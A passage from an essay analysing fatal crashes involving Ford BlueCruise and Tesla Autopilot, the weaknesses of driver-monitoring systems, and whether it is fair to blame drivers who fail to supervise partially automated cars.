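| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Driver looks at the infotainment screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Looks at the screen |
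| 0.2 s to impact | Looks at the road |

The alert eight seconds before impact came in time. The Ford was still about 267 metres from the Honda, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 70 metres. A driver who looked up at the chime and needed 1.3 seconds to react would have had more than four seconds to spare.

He evidently looked up, at least briefly, because the warnings did not escalate. But any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen, yet the system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his looks at the screen in that time reached two seconds, the longest single glance that NHTSA recommends designers of in-car screens allow for.

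Even looks of that length can delay a driver's response. The NTSB cites a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens, in which a hazard sometimes appeared just as drivers looked up from an in-car display. After looking down for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After looking down for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions.

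The San Antonio crash is better evidence for the attention premise than most crashes because the usual alternative explanations don't apply. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. He had bought the car new, had driven it for almost 12,000 miles and understood what BlueCruise could do. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station, and later told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed it, since the car hadn't alerted him in the last few seconds before the crash.

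### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both of those drivers died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

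Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the monitoring system alerted the driver for looking away. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the system's own camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone.

The camera faces the driver, so it can register the direction of her gaze but not what lies between her and the windscreen. When NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the system recorded a person looking at a phone as looking at the road. The investigators could not examine the driver's phone, and her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, so they describe phone use only as likely.

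She had also been drinking. The investigators estimated from a hospital blood test, taken about three and a half hours after the crash, that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Another test found cannabis, but they could conclude little from it because the sample had no recorded time.

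Her speed left her much less time to respond. The road curved, and the clear line of sight to the Elantra was at least 524 feet (160 metres), a distance that takes about five seconds to cover at 71 mph and nearly eight at the 45 mph speed limit. A driver who reacted in 1.3 seconds and braked hard would have had less than two seconds to spare at 71 mph, compared with more than five at the speed limit. A car that had just swerved around the Elantra may have shortened the view further, but the Ford's detailed record covered only the last two seconds, so investigators couldn't tell by how much.

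This crash is weaker evidence about the attention premise than the San Antonio crash, because a driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have hit the Elantra in any car. It is stronger evidence about the monitoring system, which failed to recognise a driver who was drunk and probably looking at a phone.

### What Ford and the NTSB made of the crashes

According to Noble, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Ford welcomed the investigation for having "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". The Ford's driver was impaired in the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda, whose blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard. His drinking may explain why the Honda was there, but not why the Ford's driver, who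 was sober, hit it. Shepardson reports a version of Ford's statement that accurately says its driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash and traced their distraction to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it also listed the inability of Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed-limiting system. That system can read speed limits and adjust the cruising speed, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

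According to Noble, Ford replied that BlueCruise doesn't work above 80 mph and that, from version 1.4 onwards, it works only with automatic emergency braking switched on. The crashed cars had version 1.0. Neither driver had switched emergency braking off, but it did not respond in either crash. In these cars, the 80 mph limit applied only to the hands-free mode. With their hands on the wheel, drivers could use the system at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB calls clearly excessive.

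In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation and asked for replies within 90 days. It wants NHTSA to require monitoring systems that add up short looks away, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of their eyes, and give warnings sooner. It asked Ford to put such systems in new vehicles and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The NTSB can't enforce these recommendations, but NHTSA can, and its own investigation of the two crashes was still open when Noble wrote.

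Stricter tests already exist. The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, sets higher standards than the Mach-E met.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
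| Phone held in front of the driver's eyes | Counted as the road | System must detect it |

In Philadelphia, a system that met the phone requirement would probably have given a warning. In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have triggered the last alert at least two seconds earlier, when the Honda was just coming into view or about to. We can't tell whether the stricter system would have warned the driver again, because the detailed record of his gaze covers only the last five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of 10. But that total includes a glance away that began at least 34 seconds before the crash, and a two-second look at the road would have restarted the count.

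Two alerts had already failed to keep his attention on the road. More warnings might have annoyed him into putting the screen aside, or he might have answered each one with another brief look at the road.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA found the same problem on a larger scale in Tesla's Autopilot. Its investigation covered 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) excludes about half of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role.

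NHTSA reported that some drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time, but it did not say how many. The finding means that a driver could satisfy the monitoring system without supervising the car, so a clean monitoring record is poor evidence that the driver was watching. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

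On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot (recall 23V838). It accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with stronger warnings. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether the update reduced misuse.

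It is much less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and on the same day opened a new one into whether the remedy was adequate, according to its *RQ24009 Open Resume*. One reason was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

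The agency also knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When it tested cars with the camera obscured, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That is troubling because the remedy relied on better warnings, but the result applies only to cars whose camera could not see the driver. The 20 crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven and how many crashes would have happened over the same distance with the old software. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

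### Asleep at the wheel in Fairfield

A sleeping driver should be the easiest case for a monitoring system, because closed eyes are far easier to detect than a wandering mind. A recent system may have failed to detect a sleeping driver in a crash in Fairfield, California, but the evidence is incomplete.

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80, where officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It passed cones, flares and flashing lights, then hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The hospital later released both, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026). The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on.

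The California Highway Patrol published dashcam footage showing how the Tesla entered the closure and hit the patrol car. It has not confirmed the driver's account, writing only that he "claimed he was asleep". As of reports published that month, it had not released the car's model or software version, and investigators had not independently established that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The car's logs could show whether it was. Authorities had not announced charges, according to Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep in his self-driving*.

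The driver's admission that he was asleep has some credibility because it did him no obvious good, but he had more reason to lie about whether the car was driving. If the logs show that FSD was off, he fell asleep while driving an ordinary car, and the crash is not evidence about monitoring. If FSD was on, the important details will be how long his eyes had been closed and whether the car gave warnings that failed to wake him or gave none.

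Digital Trends mentions a similar crash from June 2024 in Fullerton, California. A Tesla hit a parked police car, and its driver said he had been on his phone while the car was in "self-drive" mode. Again, police did not confirm which system, if any, had been active.

### Whether better monitoring prevents crashes

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of crash rates in otherwise similar cars with weak and strong monitoring, but the US data for this are poor. Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but only once they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called. Ford reported 35 such crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, and the NTSB thinks the national database probably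 misses many others.

US rules also don't require a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on. NHTSA planned to propose extending its crash recorder rules to these systems but dropped the plan in 2025.

Studies of behaviour give mixed support to monitoring. Reminders bring drivers' eyes back to the road and their hands back to the wheel for a while, as the Volvo test-track experiments showed. But in the IIHS road trial described earlier, drivers whose cars had updated attention reminders were still distracted more than 30 percent of the time. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, compared successive systems from the same manufacturer. Drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with the later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption. So if a carmaker improves its monitoring and its steering at the same time, its drivers may be no more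 attentive than before.

Drivers' beliefs about the system also matter. In an IIHS survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, 12 to 52 percent of owners, by make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. A camera can interrupt these drivers, but it doesn't correct the belief that they don't need to watch the road.

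Safety ratings may push manufacturers to improve driver monitoring. Since 2024, IIHS has rated the safeguards in Level 2 systems, including how accurately they track a driver's eyes and head and whether they detect an object like a phone in the driver's hand. Consumer Reports began its own ratings a year earlier. Both sets of ratings assess a car's design, so a good score does not show that its owners crash less. The two organisations have also disagreed about some vehicles, which the NTSB takes as a sign that the field has no agreed standard.

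Europe may provide better evidence soon. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the car is steering. It also requires crash recorders that cover the 30 seconds before a crash and include the state of the car's safety systems. Researchers should eventually be able to compare cars built before and after the change, though they will have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of other improvements in the same years.

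### Keeping the driver's hands in the task

Driver monitoring is meant to restore the driver's attention after the car has removed the reason for it. Shared steering instead leaves the driver with some of the work. The car guides the wheel towards the centre of the lane, but gently enough that the driver can easily steer slightly to one side without switching the system off.

Engineers can achieve this by lowering the force at which the system yields to the driver, which makes the car keep to the centre of the lane less precisely. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which this change improved drivers' engagement. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, which discourages them from relying on it too much. Koopman similarly argues that drivers stay ready when a system often needs help, though here the imperfection is deliberate and mild.

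Autopilot did the opposite when NHTSA tested it. It resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and switched its own steering off if they succeeded. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

Shared steering should help most with the errors that leave drivers the least time to respond. In the simulator experiment with the tight bend, some drivers lost time because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. Shared steering is less obviously useful when a car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, because holding the wheel doesn't slow the car. But people who are steering have to look where they are going, so they should at least be more likely to see the vehicle.

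There is little evidence that this lasts. George and colleagues' short simulator trials at Delft tested how people correct a silent failure, not whether they would still be attentive after months of commuting. The IIHS survey that favoured shared steering relied on what owners said they would do.

Shared steering also helps only drivers who have their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allows it, but the driver in San Antonio wasn't touching the wheel and the one in Philadelphia seems to have been resting her forearms on it. Hands-free driving is a large part of what Ford is selling, and Ford would lose that if it required customers to steer. According to Noble, Ford and General Motors both plan to launch systems in 2028 that let drivers take their eyes off the road as well.

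## Whether it is fair to blame someone for failing at such a duty

Even with good monitoring, some drivers will be looking away or thinking about something else when the car makes a mistake. The fairness premise is that it is unfair to blame drivers for failing to do the impossible. Experiments can help show which drivers this premise applies to, though they can't test the moral claim itself.

### "Ought" implies "can"

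The premise rests on a principle philosophers call "ought implies can", which says that if a person ought to do something, then that person can do it (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016). Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit accepted the principle, but a few philosophers reject it.

*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) reviews two arguments for the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. The first is that inability excuses people. If sharks would stop a swimmer from reaching a drowning man, she seems to have no duty to rescue him. The second is that nobody can sensibly deliberate about the impossible. If a gale is driving your ship onto the French coast, there is no point in asking whether to land in France.

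The main objection to the principle that "ought" implies "can" is that people can make themselves unable to do what they ought to do. Vranas (2007) imagines a student who promised a paper by 9 a.m. but went to the movies instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student argues that the obligation is gone because handing in the paper is now impossible. The professor answers that this would make a joke of morality, because people could escape any duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. The student replies that denying the principle makes a joke of morality too.

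Bradley's solution is that "ought" means different things in different conversations. It can express an ideal, which may be out of reach, guide a decision or assign blame. Guidance and blame both require that the person be able to do the thing, except that someone can also be blamed if the inability is their own fault. The professor could tell a student who had spent the month in a coma that the paper ought to be in by nine, but could not fairly blame them for not handing it in.

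On this account, SAE International can tell drivers to "constantly supervise" the car even if nobody quite manages it, because the instruction describes an ideal. But it is fair to blame a driver after a crash for failing to follow the instruction only if the driver could have done better, or was at fault for being unable to.

Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, revises the principle differently. He requires only that the person can do the thing or could have done it when the obligation began, so the student is still bound. But he limits this to single acts with a deadline and excludes standing duties, such as the duty not to murder, which are never completed. Braking for a particular vehicle is an act with a deadline, while watching the road for as long as the system is on is closer to a standing duty. His principle therefore applies more easily to a driver's failure to brake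 in one crash than to a failure to keep watching over two years of commuting.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who say that a driver "cannot" supervise an autopilot may mean any of three things.

| Meaning | Example at 108 km/h | Does it excuse the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| No human could have done it in this instance | A van changes lanes and uncovers a stationary vehicle 45 metres ahead | Yes, unless the driver's own earlier fault created the situation |
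| A human can do it at any given moment, but not at every moment | The vehicle is in view for 12 seconds, but a careful driver's mind has briefly wandered | Partly |
| Most people do not do it | The driver reads messages on the motorway, as many others do | No |

Clearing a driver completely requires evidence that no human could have prevented that particular crash. Research on reaction times provides that evidence for some crashes, such as the eight in NHTSA's Autopilot data in which the hazard was in view for less than two seconds. It does not clear the drivers in the 59 crashes where the hazard was in view for at least five seconds, though some of them may have been waiting for the car to brake.

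It would be too strict to excuse a driver only when literally no human could have corrected the car in time. In the simulator experiment with the tight bend, one of the 32 participants kept the car in its lane, and it would be odd to blame the other 31 because one succeeded. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would excuse anyone in a situation where the average driver had no real chance. This seems right, since drivers aren't negligent just because a racing driver could have reacted in time.

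The evidence on attention supports only the claim that people can't watch at every moment. Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals as time passed, but they could have noticed any particular signal they missed. Likewise, a driver who fails to notice a stationary vehicle while daydreaming could have noticed it.

Evidence that many drivers are inattentive does even less to excuse them. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distraction contributed to 28.7 percent of crashes involving vehicles with low-level automation and 9.8 percent of other crashes. Fatigue contributed to 18.5 and 12.1 percent. Journalists don't report a random sample of crashes, and some drivers may not have been using the automation at the time. But even if most drivers were distracted, this would not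 show that they couldn't help it. Widespread failure is an excuse only when people fail despite trying hard, so the fact that most drivers speed now and then doesn't excuse speeding.

### A driver who attends 99.9 percent of the time

Suppose a driver has a 99.9 percent chance of paying attention in any given minute, independently of other minutes. Someone who covers 15,000 km a year at 100 km/h drives for 300 hours, or 18,000 minutes, in two years. The chance of never lapsing in that time is 0.999^18,000, or about 1.5 in 100 million.

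This driver is practically certain to break a duty to watch constantly, but will be inattentive for only about 18 minutes in those two years. If the car makes one potentially fatal error a year, at a random time, the driver has a 99.8 percent chance of paying attention during both errors. Over 50 years, the chance of paying attention during all 50 errors is about 95 percent. The duty therefore achieves nearly all of its purpose even though the driver sometimes breaks it.

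The tiny chance of a perfect record depends on the assumption that lapses are independent, but real lapses come in stretches. If the driver were still attentive 99.9 percent of the time but daydreamed for three minutes at a time, the same 18 minutes of lapses would make up about six daydreams, and the chance of having none would rise to about 1 in 400.

Whether lapses coincide with errors matters more. Drivers relax where the car has always done well, so someone who attends 99.9 percent of the time overall may attend much less on the stretch where a rare error occurs. The 99.9 percent figure is also generous, since drivers in one of the IIHS trials were distracted more than 30 percent of the time. A driver who attends only 70 percent of the time would be inattentive during about one potentially fatal error every three years, and could hardly excuse this by saying that everyone slips occasionally.

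Theologians have long debated a similar question, whether God can justly punish people for sinning if nobody can avoid sin altogether. Paths of Love's *Are We Obliged to Do the Impossible?* quotes Aquinas's view that a sin is voluntary as long as the person could have avoided that particular sin. By this reasoning, the driver is responsible for each lapse, even if a lapse was certain to happen eventually.

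Potter (2003), in *Moral Dilemmas and Inevitable Sin*, disagrees. He argues that if we ought to avoid each sin, we ought to avoid all of them, and since "ought" implies "can", we must be able to. If we couldn't, nobody could blame us. He imagines terrorists forcing a man named Ezra to buy something in a shopping mall. They will kill a hostage for every cent he spends, and all the hostages if he buys nothing. Ezra can avoid any particular purchase, but he cannot avoid causing a death, so he is not to blame if he buys the cheapest thing in the mall.

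A driver is less constrained than Ezra, because watching the road this minute doesn't force the driver to miss something in the next, though it may make a miss slightly more likely if watching is tiring. Many small duties also probably don't add up to one enormous duty. A proofreader's duty to catch each misprint, for example, is different from a duty to deliver a flawless encyclopaedia.

Potter accepts that his argument does not refute a weaker claim, that a perfect record is possible but extremely unlikely. This weaker claim describes the driver better. Even if it is true, he thinks it would be almost unjust to hold someone to account for a single minor mistake, since a person who is almost certain to slip is "almost blameless" for slipping. That is reasonable for a driver who attends 99.9 percent of the time, but it does not excuse one who attends 70 percent of the time, because almost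 anyone could do better than that.

A court would have to look at more than the moment of the crash to tell these two drivers apart. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates*, explains that courts usually don't do this under tort law, the civil law of compensation for harm. They treat a driver who rarely lapses and one who lapses all the time alike if each causes a crash, and hold neither liable if neither does. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, object that a lapse is not necessarily negligence, since reasonable people also lapse from time to time.

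People tend to judge machines more leniently than other people. Fennell discusses a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside one patient in a million. The surgeon looks negligent, because one more check would have been easy. If a sponge-counting machine fails equally often, people are likely to judge it on its whole record and ask whether anyone could have built a better one at a sensible cost. When a supervised car crashes, the driver has to answer for the last five seconds, while the manufacturer can cite millions of kilometres driven without a crash.

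A driver monitoring system could in principle provide the driver's long-run record too, but it would have to be more accurate than the system in the San Antonio crash.

Fennell sees a case for making even careful drivers pay for their lapses. Courts can't easily tell an unavoidable lapse from an avoidable one, and if careful drivers don't pay, their victims bear the loss. Liability for lapses also works like a tax on risky activity, because people who drive more lapse more. These are good reasons to make a driver pay compensation, but they don't show that a careful driver has done anything shameful.

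### Blame as a false statement

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to blaming such drivers mainly because doing so may amount to lying about them. They draw on the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch, who argue that when the state convicts someone of a crime, it tells the public that the person has done wrong. If the person has not, the state has committed "moral defamation". Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin extend this to negligence. When the state holds a driver responsible for a death, it says that the driver's inattention allowed someone to die. If the driver had no real chance to prevent the death, the accusation is false, and the state's authority makes it especially damaging.

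The argument is strong for the checker, who was watching the car and the road and ran out of time. It is untrue that this driver killed someone through inattention. The argument does not help the driver in San Antonio, who was inattentive and could still have stopped when the last alert came.

A careful driver who has one unlucky lapse is harder to judge. The driver was inattentive and someone died as a result, but the driver took no less care than we can reasonably expect of people. An official report could therefore describe the lapse without condemning the person.

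Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically lack the reaction speed and attention span to intervene, it is wrong to blame a driver who "could not prevent" the crash. But people may typically fail at a task over many hours and still have a real chance of succeeding at any given moment. Their argument is therefore stronger for drivers who had no time to react than for drivers who had time and weren't looking.

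### Fault before the lapse

A driver who could not have reacted may still have been at fault earlier. Bradley's exception for people who are to blame for their own inability covers such a driver. The exception follows from a principle he finds independently plausible, that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. The driver is therefore at fault only if they made a bad choice earlier and could have foreseen what it might lead to.

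The driver in Philadelphia had been drinking before she used BlueCruise. If the alcohol left her unable to react to the stationary cars, she is to blame for that inability. The same is true of someone who sets out exhausted and falls asleep, since people usually feel sleepy first, and of someone who chooses to lean back and rest because the car seems to be driving well. Prior fault justifies blame in all these cases, but the blame is for the earlier choice, so a driver who made the same choice and got home safely deserves as much blame.

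The claim that the driver is at fault simply for switching the system on is much less convincing. Unlike the student who neglected the paper to go to the movies, a driver who uses a legal product as the manual describes hasn't neglected anything. If switching it on were wrong because attention is bound to fade, the driver's real duty would be never to use the system. The company that sold it and the regulator that allowed it would then have made the same mistake, with far better information than the driver had.

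Most drivers also have little reason to foresee the problem. Minds wander involuntarily, and people often notice only afterwards. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider requiring drivers to pull over when they are no longer alert, perhaps with the help of monitoring technology. They doubt that this would work but treat it as an empirical question. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after a half-hour break, so a driver who knew this and supervised for three hours without stopping might bear some blame. For drivers who have not been told, prior fault can justify little more than a warning.

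### Accepting the terms of use

Another reply is that drivers agreed to supervise the car when they bought it or switched it on. Many people reason this way. In an online experiment, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 2022) asked people who was responsible for an imaginary crash. Participants who held the driver responsible often said the driver had chosen to use such a car or should have known what the manual required.

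But agreeing to do something doesn't make a person able to do it. When someone promises to hold their breath for an hour and fails, we might blame them for making a foolish promise, if they knew better, but not for breaking it.

An agreement can still settle who pays. A person who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend defaults, without having done anything wrong. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen similarly distinguishes being blameworthy from being liable to bear a harm. He discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a conscientious driver who maintains the car well and drives alertly, but loses control in freak circumstances and is about to hit a pedestrian. Although the driver deserves no criticism, McMahan thinks that if one of them has to suffer, it should be the driver, who chose to do something that puts others at risk.

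McMahan's example is controversial because he concludes that the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence. Asking a driver to help pay a hospital bill demands much less. Kauppinen also treats liability as a matter of degree. A conscientious driver has a partial excuse, and one rushing a heart attack patient to hospital may not be liable at all.

Voluntary acceptance of the risk therefore supports making the driver pay compensation, but not blaming them. It doesn't show that the driver should pay all of the compensation. Mach-E owners could hardly have accepted the risk from a limit that the manual didn't mention. The manufacturer also made a voluntary choice that puts other people at risk, and it usually knows more about the risk than the buyer does.

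### A duty that helps even when people break it

A rule can save lives even if nobody follows it perfectly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million cars make 1,000 potentially fatal errors in a year. If drivers who are told to watch catch 900 of them and drivers who aren't told catch 300, the instruction prevents 600 crashes. If the real effect were anything like this, it would be a mistake to drop the instruction because nobody can watch constantly.

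The 600 prevented crashes are a reason to give the instruction and to remind drivers of it, but we can't infer from them whether the drivers in the other 100 crashes deserve blame. Some of those drivers may have been on the phone, and others may have had only half a second to react.

The prospect of blame probably adds little to drivers' motivation to keep watching, since they already risk their own lives when they stop. This weakens the argument that blaming all 100 is justified because it makes everyone else more attentive. The telephone message in Mackworth's experiment gives that argument some support, because it showed that vigilance responds to motivation. But the message came in the middle of the task, while blame comes months after a crash. Blame may also discourage people from picking up a phone, which is a choice, more than it discourages daydreaming.

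Koopman argues that blaming inattentive supervisors will not produce good safety outcomes unless the car also helps them stay attentive. Elsewhere in their paper, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. On that view, if people have a right not to be falsely condemned, the state can't condemn a blameless driver to make others more attentive, even if doing so would work.

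The duty to supervise an autopilot is useful enough to justify instructing and warning drivers. Its usefulness could also justify fining them for using a phone, whether or not they crash, because they can easily avoid using one.

### The moral crumple zone

If we blame people without considering what they could have done, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this often happens with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

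One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed "human error". The operators had made the accident worse, but so had the engineers who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored trouble with the filters.

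Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it hands over as designed and the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned by that standard.

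Level 2 cars have much the same arrangement, except that the car does not have to give the driver any time to take over. Ford could truthfully say that investigators had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, because the cars had worked as designed.

Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones, and discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety features built into the car, a Volvo, were disabled while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the police might seek charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

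These examples show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Elish describes a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months tracing the cause. Someone in a crumple zone can still be at fault. The safety driver, for example, may have been watching a video. The concept is a reason to look at the designers and managers as well as the person at the wheel, but it doesn't determine how much blame each of them deserves.

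Beckers and colleagues' experiment provides more systematic evidence. They gave each of 250 people one of five descriptions of a driver in a partially automated car. The driver was paying attention, briefly or deeply distracted by the entertainment system, or briefly or deeply lost in thought. In every description, the car met an unfamiliar situation and signalled for the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so and crashed.

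Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not hold them any less responsible. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility more than 50 points higher than the car's or the manufacturer's. They held drivers whose minds had wandered about as responsible as drivers who had chosen to use the screen. Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch between responsibility and ability a "culpability gap", and argue that drivers should be held less responsible when they are less able to avoid a crash.

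The participants may have been right about the drivers who chose to read the news, because those drivers had reduced their own ability and so prior fault applies. The result is more troubling for the daydreamers, who had made no such choice. But the researchers asked how "responsible" each party was, which can mean causing a crash, having a duty, owing money or deserving blame. Most participants also had little or no experience of driving such cars, and nobody had told them how hard supervision is.

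Koopman suggests that investigators who attribute a crash to an inattentive driver should also ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and, if so, whether the car did anything to reduce the risk, such as slowing down. These questions don't excuse the driver, but they extend the investigation to the car. In the San Antonio crash, the system gave an alert and then counted a brief look at the road as proof of attention.

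### Paying without blame

Victims still need compensation when nobody deserves blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin compare two ways of making users pay for crashes when users have no duty to supervise the car. In one, all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly based on how far they drive. In the other, the person using the car at the time is personally responsible for the crash.

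Suppose, as before, that a million users have about 7,500 accidents a year. If each accident costs €100,000 (an invented figure), sharing the cost means that each user pays about €750 a year. Under individual responsibility, each user who has an accident owes €100,000, and everyone else owes nothing.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject individual responsibility because the users who crash did exactly what other users did and were unlucky. A defender of individual responsibility might reply that we already let luck affect how we blame drivers. Many people drive a little too fast, and we judge the one who hits a child far more harshly than the rest. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that luck can make this moral difference, but only if the driver did something wrong. A faultless driver who hits a child will feel terrible but has no reason to blame themselves.

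Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that no driver is entirely without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly puts other people at some risk. If the slightest fault let luck decide how guilty someone is, every driver who hit a child would be gravely guilty, however carefully they drove. They find this absurd. Conduct ranges from perfect to terrible by degrees, so it makes no sense for luck to greatly affect the guilt of someone slightly at fault if it doesn't affect the guilt of someone without fault.

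This is a good argument against blaming the unlucky user, but a weaker one against making them pay. If every user has insurance, the insurer pays the €100,000 and recovers it through everyone's premiums, so individual responsibility becomes financially close to the shared scheme. The remaining difference is that the user is still blamed, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin have the best reason to reject that part.

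A shared scheme would need changing for Level 2 cars, because their drivers do have a duty to watch. If everyone paid the same, a driver who reads on the motorway would pay no more than one who almost never looks away. Insurers could instead charge according to behaviour rather than crashes. Fennell mentions that some already give discounts to drivers who let a smartphone record their speeding and hard braking. If premiums were based on attention, drivers who often stop watching would pay more before anyone was hurt, but all drivers would have to let an insurer see what a camera records of their eyes.

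## How courts have divided blame between driver and manufacturer

In the best-known cases, no court has excused a driver on the grounds that supervising the car was impossible, though two of the drivers entered pleas before a jury could consider that argument. In one lawsuit against Tesla, victims had more success arguing that the company should have expected its customers to stop paying attention.

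### What counts as negligence

A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done about it. The exact event doesn't have to be foreseeable. A driver reading a phone at 108 km/h can't know that a lorry is standing in the lane beyond the next bend, but can foresee hitting something, and that is normally enough. Not knowing that the autopilot would make a particular error is therefore a weak defence, unless the driver had no reason to expect even that general kind of error.

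The premise that the driver has too little time to react fits more easily into ordinary negligence law. If a van changes lanes and uncovers a stationary vehicle 45 metres ahead, even a reasonable driver would hit it, so hitting it isn't careless. A driver who was looking at a phone at that moment was careless, but the carelessness didn't cause the crash, because watching the road would not have prevented it.

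The premise about attention is harder to reconcile with the reasonable person standard, because courts rarely imagine a reasonable person daydreaming. Cooter and Porat object to this.

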